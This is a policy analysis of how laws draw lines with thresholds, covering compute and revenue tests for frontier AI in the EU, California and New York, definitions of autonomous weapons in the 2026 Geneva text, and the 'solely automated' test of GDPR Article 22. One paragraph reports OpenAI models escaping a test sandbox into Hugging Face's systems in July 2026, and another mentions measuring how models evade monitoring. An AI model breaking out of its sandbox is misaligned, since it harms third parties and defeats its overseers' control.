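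The weight limit fits the purpose less well. A skeet at 3.4 kilograms has much the same sensors and safeguards as a submunition at 4.1, and adding 700 grams of steel to the skeet would not make it safer for a farmer. The weight limit is useful mainly because it keeps out cheap bomblets in large numbers, and the limit of nine submunitions already does much to exclude them.

### Training compute in the EU, California and New York

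AI laws have no obvious equivalent of weight. Most laws that single out the most powerful models use training compute, which they count as the total number of operations, however long the training takes. The usual abbreviation, FLOPs, is easy to misread. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

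Engineers estimate the number of operations in the main training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training data). Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Llama 3.1 is therefore above the threshold in the EU AI Act and below the one in California. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

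SB 53 sets a fixed threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the stricter duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A California Assembly committee introduced a $100 million revenue test in July 2025 to spare start-ups, and legislators later raised the figure in response to opposition, according to an Assembly analysis that September.

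New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models, according to JD Supra. The Act also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and introduced a revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as identical to California's.

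| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25, open to rebuttal; the Commission may designate others | None |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for most of the stricter duties |
| RAISE Act, original | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in computing costs; distilled models over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
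| RAISE Act, current | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the stricter duties |

The current version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's notice). Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

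Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the changes took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.27 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to change Llama without becoming a provider, but if it used the same amount to train its own model, the Act would presume systemic risk.

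California's rule may have the opposite fault and cover developers it was not meant to. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes that SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning. The total also includes the original training run. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 6 × 10^24 of its own, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. Read literally, the rule makes the start-up a frontier developer for doing about 6% of the computation, but not the company that did the rest. Without $500 million in revenue, the start-up would face only the lighter duties.

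### Frontier models below 10^26

By December 2026, training compute was no longer a reliable measure of capability. That month, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

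In a forum discussion, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) passed on a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes the later stages of training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more compute. Anthropic may therefore still be a frontier developer, but many of its models are not legally frontier models.

SB 53 attaches some duties to the company and others to the model. A large developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety plan. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, and a Claude model below that threshold does not count as one, however capable it is. The law would not apply at all to a company whose models all stayed below the threshold, even if it had $10 billion in revenue.

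The disclosure also bears on a dispute about a lower threshold. A federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have set the threshold at 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, four days before Kaplan's figures came out, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If frontier models can be trained with less than 10^26, they are much closer to the threshold than Sacks thought. He may still be right about start-ups, because more of them will reach 10^25 as computing gets cheaper.

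### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for using training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Training also requires chips, electricity and money, so a large run is hard to hide in a company's accounts. A compute threshold would also spare nearly every company that uses AI from having to prove that its software is harmless.

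These arguments support using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but they give weaker support for using it as the only test. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the current thresholds have no strong technical basis. President Biden's administration chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of systems may come to cover hundreds.

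The Center for Data Innovation also describes how capable models can stay below the compute threshold. Better methods achieve the same ability with less computing. Distillation passes on much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and this doesn't count as training compute.

Kaplan's disclosure makes the second problem more serious than the first. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has some paperwork to do, but the developer of a dangerous model below it may have no duties under the law. The EU's approach handles this better, because the Commission can designate a model that falls short of 10^25. *California SB 53* (2025) includes no such power, although the California Legislature finds in it that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic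 risks and need further legislation.

Replacing compute with another single number might not help. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards, makes a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may bring its own safety risks. He would rather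 combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

Even when a numerical threshold covers the right developer, another clause can exclude the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 was written for developers like OpenAI. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

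### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI law should regulate companies rather than individual models. The law would cover a firm once its yearly spending on AI research passed a large sum, such as $1 billion, and the firm's duties would apply to everything it did. Many of the risks involve the company as a whole. Thieves may steal model weights from its servers, and staff may use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders learn of it. A company also can't escape such a rule by training several models just under a compute threshold.

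Company tests can miss small firms with dangerous models. A group that distilled a leading model for a few million dollars would be far below any such threshold. Revenue tests can also miss laboratories that are rich but sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product. Under SB 53 it could train the most powerful model in the world and still not be a large frontier developer, whereas a test based on spending would cover it.

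In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI laboratories put into recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill uses a ranking and a share instead of fixed amounts of money and compute. "Five" will not go out of date as 10^26 has, but someone has to rank the laboratories, and the bill would cover the fifth even if it were harmless and leave out the sixth even if it were dangerous.

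A cap on a share is also easier to satisfy than a cap on an amount. Under a 10% limit, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for self-improvement. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, it could use 20,000 for self-improvement and speed up that research without breaking the rule.

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because rules aimed only at the largest models could give "a false sense of security", but a year later he signed SB 53 with its 10^26 threshold. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his administration recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards would not need a threshold, but the state would have to find another way to spare a two-person start-up the work expected of OpenAI.

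### Meeting the numbers on paper

| Number | Who holds the evidence | How to comply without reducing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% after 30 days, 1 in 1,000 after 120 days | The government or manufacturer that ran the tests | Test new mines in mild weather on firm ground |
| Signal of 8 grams of iron | Anyone with the mine and a detector | Fit a removable metal ring and leave it off in the field |
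| Fewer than ten submunitions, over 4 kg each | Anyone with the munition and a scale | Load nine into a bomb built for twelve; add steel |
| 10^25 or 10^26 operations | The developer | Distil a larger model; leave some computing out of the total |
| A third of the original compute | Two companies that may not share records | Stop just short of a third |
| $500 million in revenue | The company's accountants and tax authorities | Put off selling the product |

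Tricks with physical objects are the easiest to catch, because another government can obtain a shell and open it. An outsider can't work out from a finished AI model how many operations were used to train it. They can only estimate the number by guessing the size of the model and its training data, and according to Kaplan, such guesses about Claude have been too high.

Even honest developers can arrive at different totals for the same model. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. SB 53 mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. A model might use 6 × 10^25 operations for initial training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate its synthetic data. Its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the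 European method but 8 × 10^25 under a literal reading of SB 53, so it would not be a frontier model under the California law.

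## How governments defined an autonomous weapon

Definitions of autonomous weapons rely on tests of human involvement, although there is no unit for how much a person contributes to an attack. By contrast, an inspector can weigh a submunition and a developer can count operations. The United States, Britain and China each used a different test, and the test in the 2026 Geneva text is close to the American one.

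### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article on the definitional debate, calls the directive's wording the most commonly cited state definition. The current version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The words "once activated" and "further" imply that a person still switches the weapon on and sends it somewhere, but it counts as autonomous if nobody has to act again before it fires.

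An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can be semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in its view.

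One of these classes is defined by capability ("can select") and the other by purpose ("intended to only engage"). A missile with software that can choose among ships may therefore count as semi-autonomous if the navy intends to fire it only at ships that an officer has picked.

The directive uses its classes to determine how much review a weapon needs, but it does not ban any weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by senior officials, and so are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden attack. Most other autonomous weapons need those officials' approval before development starts and again before troops receive them, though the department can waive this review. Every weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify what level is appropriate.

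### The British and Chinese definitions

British military doctrine set a far higher standard for autonomy in 2011 and kept it in 2017. It required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action based on that understanding. It classed a system without these abilities as automated, even if the system selected its own targets.

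No machine of the time could do this, so ministers could truthfully say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, even though Royal Navy ships carried guns that could shoot down missiles without a human command. In 2018, a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments and made it hard for Britain to take part in the international debate. When another Lords committee examined autonomous weapons in 2023, the government had no working definition.

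The old British definition required an autonomous weapon to understand higher-level intent. A drone that runs a language model and receives the order "keep vehicles off that bridge" arguably does, so the definition might cover it in 2026. It would still leave out a simple weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored pattern.

China's definition is even narrower. In a 2018 paper for the CCW expert group, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system. In 2022, it used them to describe the systems it considers unacceptable.

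- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China introduced the list with the words "include but not be limited to", but the natural reading is that an unacceptable weapon must have all five features, so each added condition excludes more weapons. The third is the easiest to avoid, because a manufacturer only has to fit a radio link and an abort command. The list does not cover a weapon that flies on after an enemy jams that link. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

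### Three weapons under four definitions

The Geneva text, as quoted in Sari's article for EJIL: Talk!, covers a system only if it can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under a subparagraph on decisions people make before the attack, a weapon is still covered even if someone has programmed a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, into it. The subparagraph excludes a weapon when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or a "specific group of targets".

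Three existing types of weapon show how much the definitions differ. Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires without a command. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks any radar whose signal matches its stored list, and in the original version no operator approves the particular radar it attacks. With a kind of small drone now common in Ukraine, a pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres in case jamming cuts the radio link.

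| Weapon | US directive | Older British definition | China's five characteristics | 2026 Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Outside | Outside: the crew can stop it, and it does not learn | Probably covered |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Outside | Outside: it attacks only radars, and it does not learn | Covered |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside: a pilot picks the target | Outside: a pilot picks the target |

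No weapon in the table meets the British or Chinese definition, not even Harpy, which has been in service for decades. A ban based on either definition would not have required its supporters to give up any weapons.

The American and Geneva results match, apparently because the wording is similar. The chosen-target exception has much the same effect as the American semi-autonomous class, and its phrase "specific group of targets" is very close to the directive's "specific target groups". The important difference is that the directive's class depends on what the weapon is intended to engage, while the Geneva exception depends on what the personnel actually determined.

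Phalanx is the least certain entry. It is designed to stop missiles, but it can also kill people, which is what counts under a capability test. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, and the two crew members survived by ejecting. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 31 August, Czechia asked the expert group to avoid any reading that would automatically cover missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles. It wanted coverage to depend on what the crew and the machine each do in a particular operation.

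The drone's classification is also uncertain. If smoke breaks the lock and the software picks another vehicle of the same type, nobody has chosen that vehicle, so the programming clause applies. The drone then falls inside the description because of a feature its pilot may never have used.

### How the Geneva wording changed

The chair of the expert group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Its characterization of autonomous weapons went through more versions than most other passages. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists revisions of the characterization on 3 and 4 September 2025, and a separate note from the chair on the weapons' critical functions on 5 September.

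| Draft | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | It can identify, select and engage a target | No operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks"; setting target parameters does not count |
| 5 June 2026 | The same | No human operating the system intervenes; new exception for a target or group that personnel determine |
| 31 August 2026 | Its parts operate together to do so "with lethal force" | The exception also requires personnel to determine "the moment of engagement" |
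| 4 September 2026 | It is capable of doing so in a way that results in loss of life | No human being operating the system intervenes; exception for a "specific group of targets" |

#### "Identify"

Under an early version of the text, a weapon qualified if it either identified or selected a target and then engaged it. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair later dropped identification and restored it in December 2025. A weapon now had to identify, select and engage a target to qualify, which several observers thought would narrow the text.

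Suppose an officer identifies ten trucks as an enemy convoy, and a group of drones selects which to hit and in what order. Under the December wording, the drones may fall outside the definition because they select and engage targets but a person identified them. Norway called accepting the cumulative list a big concession. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 31 August, it agreed only because the same draft made clear that setting a target's parameters does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

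The word "identify" could also exclude crude weapons. A gun that fires at anything warm detects something, but its maker could claim that it never identifies anything. South Africa proposed the stricter requirement that a system can "positively identify" a target, which it hoped would help with accountability. Norway agreed that weapons ought to be able to do this but objected to putting it in the description, because the text would then exclude systems that cannot reliably identify their targets, which are the most worrying ones. The older British definition had the same fault of excluding machines that do their job badly.

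#### "User" and "operator"

The December draft also replaced "user" with "operator". The text defines neither word, but "user" could include a commander who orders a mission from headquarters, whereas an operator is normally the person at the controls. If only an operator's intervention counts, a commander's earlier planning does not exclude a weapon from the definition, so the change probably made the definition cover more systems.

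The chosen-target exception later reversed part of this. It refers to personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack", which plainly includes the commander. But the commander's choice counts only if he or she selects particular targets, and a general order to attack tanks would not be enough.

By June 2026 the draft had dropped the phrase "in the execution of these tasks", which had tied the human's intervention to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Without it, a government could argue that a sailor who switches Phalanx to automatic has intervened. The American directive rules out this argument with the words "once activated" and "further". The Geneva text has no equivalent, but its programming clause also suggests that switching a weapon on does not count as intervention. If it did count, almost no weapon would fit the description.

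#### Loss of life

The expert group's name included the word "lethal", but the laws of war have no category of lethal weapons. The December draft removed an earlier passage defining "lethal" and changed "death" to "loss of life". It also included a clause under which a system still fits the description even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)).

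Russia, the United States, India, Israel and South Korea also wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality. Russia's version would have required a system to engage targets while "causing death to a person". Norway answered that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until it had been fired and the deaths were known. When the chair put "with lethal force" on the screen that afternoon, Panama asked what would happen to a civilian who lost a limb but survived. The chair acknowledged that he needed the phrase to get consensus. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland just "force", which would have excluded jammers and surveillance equipment without requiring a definition of lethality.

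The adopted wording refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair put on record that "is capable of" applies to this phrase too, so a weapon can meet the definition before it has killed anyone. Read alone, the phrase sounds like the test that Norway had warned about. The definition covers an anti-tank munition even if the tank turns out to be empty, because the munition could have killed a crew. It does not cover a weapon that can only jam a radar with radio noise.

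China's objection to this approach has some merit. Its delegate described a system meant to mark targets or light up a battlefield, which in extreme circumstances might hit and kill someone. Almost any heavy object falling from the sky could do the same. The text does not require the capability to be significant, so excluding such equipment depends on common sense or later negotiation.

#### Targets chosen in advance

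The exception for chosen targets caused the longest argument. Governments generally agreed that a weapon is not autonomous if a person picks the exact target, but they disagreed about whether the exception also applies when a person picks a group of targets.

The ICRC told the meeting that "group of targets" might mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. An officer could then release a munition with instructions to attack tanks, and the weapon would fall outside the description even though it selected each tank itself. Pakistan made the same point about the paragraph's structure. Armies usually describe groups by their characteristics, and the programming clause keeps a weapon within the description if people have only set the characteristics of its targets. If describing a group that way also satisfied the exception, the exception would cancel the clause.

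The chair added "specific" before "group of targets". The ICRC, Austria and others preferred "group of specific targets", which would have made clear that a person had picked each member. Russia rejected this wording because it wanted to be able to treat a group as a single target. Mexico proposed dropping groups and referring only to "the specific target or targets". That was the clearest wording proposed, since a person would have had to choose each vehicle in an attack on six.

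The chair kept his phrase and explained it for the record on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Under his explanation, a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system decides what to attack falls under the programming clause and stays within the definition. This settles Pakistan's main worry, at least for anyone who accepts the explanation. The explanation is less helpful when an officer draws a box on a map and orders an attack on the armoured company inside it. The company is a particular formation, but if a second one drives into the box, the weapon has to decide which vehicles belong to the group.

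#### How long a weapon may search

Brazil pointed out another gap in the exception, which was meant to exclude ordinary fire-and-forget missiles from the definition. Those missiles reach their targets soon after launch, while the operator still has a good idea of what is there. But a loitering munition might search for one chosen vehicle for hours or days, and by the time it strikes, the vehicle may be parked outside a school. Brazil wanted the exception to apply only if personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

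The chair's draft that afternoon used "the moment of engagement" instead. Britain pointed out that nobody determines the precise moment of engagement for mines, loitering munitions or even guided bombs. Singapore made the same point about torpedoes, and India about cruise missiles. The extra words might have excluded all these weapons from the exception.

The delegates disagreed about whether the added words would broaden or narrow the exclusion. Nigeria feared that they would broaden it. Türkiye correctly explained that they would narrow it, because a weapon would have to meet two conditions instead of one to be excluded. Türkiye opposed the addition because more weapons would be covered, and Pakistan supported it for the same reason. The confusion shows how hard it is to follow an exception to an inclusion in a live negotiation.

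Britain then proposed "circumstances of engagement", and the United States proposed "the timing of the attack". The chair left the choice open. His explanation on 4 September covers who determined the targets but not how long the weapon may search for them. If the exception depends only on who chose the target, the description excludes a munition that searches for one particular truck for two days but includes one that takes thirty seconds to choose between two trucks.

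### Agreement with reservations

The last session ran over. The chair stopped the clock on Friday 4 September so that delegates could finish within their mandate, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday, according to AFP.

Sari calls the formula a mixed success, since it describes these weapons in detail but leaves key questions for later negotiators. Sari also considers "operating together" looser than "functionally integrated", the phrase earlier drafts used for the components, though the chair considered the two equivalent. Their disagreement suggests that governments may adopt a consensus text without agreeing on which machines it covers.

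Türkiye recorded its interpretation a few hours before the adoption. It treats the characterization as descriptive and open to change. It also stated that the text's references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. In its view, a system may navigate, protect itself and carry out other autonomous functions within limits that a person authorized beforehand. Where the report uses the word "must", Türkiye accepts only the obligations that each state already has, and it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. It also does not accept the report as a step towards a binding treaty.

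These reservations leave paragraph 25 unchanged but deprive many of the provisions that depend on it of their effect. A weapon may meet the description without placing any new duty on its owner. France argued during the talks that a narrow text would not create a legal void, because a weapon outside the description remains subject to the laws of war. But if only existing law applies whether or not a weapon meets the description, the outcome of the dispute about groups of targets matters much less.

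Opinions on the report as a whole differed about as much. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. Russia welcomed the report and said in the same statement that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

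The Review Conference opened on 16 November with a video message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who asked governments to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*). They agreed only to the two years of "elaboration", which leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The last clause of the characterization allows for later modification and for the inclusion or exclusion of particular types of system, so governments that wanted missile defences or loitering munitions excluded can ask again during those two years.

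### The debate about the Pentagon's definitions

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan favors updating the Pentagon's definitions over rewriting them.

There is a good case for keeping the existing definition. It does not mention AI, so it covers both a radar-guided gun from the 1980s and a drone with a neural network. Weapons programmes have used its categories since 2012, and the Geneva text draws on them. New terms would force officials to reclassify existing weapons and might reopen questions that diplomats spent three years settling.

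But some of the old words, most clearly "select", fit new weapons badly. If software ranks fifty possible targets and an operator approves the top one after three seconds, the operator has formally selected it, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The directive's classes are also written as if a weapon stays in one class, but a software update can move a drone from one to another. The directive requires a new review when changes to a system alter how it works, but someone has to recognise the update as such a change.

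An update could address both problems without changing the basic definition. It could specify what an operator must know and do for a choice to count as selection, and classify a weapon by the most autonomous mode its software allows. The second change would move many weapons out of the semi-autonomous class and into senior review, which is probably the department's strongest reason to resist it.

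### Anthropic, OpenAI and "human control"

The directive's wording became commercially important in February 2026, when the department and Anthropic disputed a contract. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

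Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objection to fully autonomous weapons on 26 February. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He described such weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic said it had offered to help with research on reliability, and that the department's last proposal came with legal language that would have let the department set the safeguards aside.

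The department said the safeguards were unnecessary because the law already settled what the military could do, and it objected in principle to a supplier having a veto over operational decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". When Anthropic let a deadline pass on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

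The two sides' written positions on weapons were similar. Both defined the weapons they opposed by the complete absence of people, and almost no weapon meets that definition, since a person launches a Harpy and a person supervises a Phalanx. Amodei's statement is somewhat broader because it also mentions selecting and engaging targets, which on a natural reading would cover the Harpy. The real dispute was about who would decide, and a vague phrase in a contract gives a large advantage to whichever party gets to interpret it.

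OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline and then published extracts. Under the contract, the department may use the system for all lawful purposes and will not use it to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract's next sentence cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for the testing that such systems must undergo.

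This clause has no human-involvement test of its own, so its reach depends on what other rules require. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", along with testing and review. It does not require a human to control each engagement, and it lets the department field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. A department lawyer could fairly conclude that no policy "requires human control" of a Harpy that has passed its review, in which case the clause would not apply. The clause would most clearly apply to nuclear weapons, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use them.

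OpenAI considers its agreement much stronger than that. The company lists directing autonomous weapons among its red lines and says the contract holds the department to current law and policy, even if these later change. This matters because the department writes its own directives and could otherwise loosen the limit by revising one. However, the date appears in the published sentence on testing, not in the one on human control.

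OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the definition. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety systems in place and involves staff with security clearances. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in the cloud, so the cloud restriction keeps the model out of many weapons, whatever "control" means in the contract. The restriction would not stop a cloud model from drawing up the drone's target list beforehand.

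Like Türkiye's reservation in Geneva, the clause accepts a limit to the extent that existing rules already impose one. Such wording is easy to sign and never contradicts other law, and it is a reasonable choice for a company that thinks the existing rules are adequate. It adds very little for anyone who wanted the limit because those rules seemed too weak.

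## Laws on automated decisions and the human who takes them out of scope

Laws on automated decisions, like Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 Geneva text, do not cover a system if a person is sufficiently involved. A bank or an employer can therefore affect whether the law applies by giving a member of staff a part in the decision. These laws apply to ordinary firms, so there is some evidence of how firms respond to them.

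### "Solely" in GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

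The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. On that reading, a clerk who presses "confirm" 500 times a day would take all 500 decisions out of the article. Under the authorities' guidelines, revised in February 2018, a firm cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If staff routinely apply an automated profile and have no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

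The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic.

### The SCHUFA ruling

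Two companies can also split a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan to a person known in the court case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor, and said that its clients made the decisions. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it had not calculated it.

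A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions of Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in December 2023, nobody disputed that software produced the score, but it was unclear whether a score is a "decision". The court held that it is if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The CJEU's summary describes such scoring as "prohibited in principle", so it needs one of the article's exceptions.

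The court was worried about evasion. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its warning of a gap in legal protection if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's act as the decision. The court also noted that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

After this ruling, Article 22 can apply even if a bank employee takes the final step, depending on how heavily the bank relies on the score. But the court set no threshold, and it took the words "in almost all cases" from the German court's description of the facts. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores surely draws strongly on the scores, while one that refuses 60% could argue that it does not. Whether Article 22 covers SCHUFA's scoring also depends on how its clients use the scores, which SCHUFA may not know.

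### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions. The most important change would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

The word "solely" would have stayed, so the test of human involvement would have been the same. A firm that failed the test could more easily have used an exception, so it would have had less reason to employ a nominal reviewer. But more people would have faced decisions that no human had considered beforehand.

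The proposal soon met opposition among the member states. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the Council's first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. The Commission had proposed that change alongside the changes to the AI Act, but the data protection and AI parts then "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026. Until Parliament and the Council agree on the data protection part, the 2016 wording remains in force.

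### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council chose a wider phrase than "solely" for Local Law 144, which covers tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law does not require any particular ratio.

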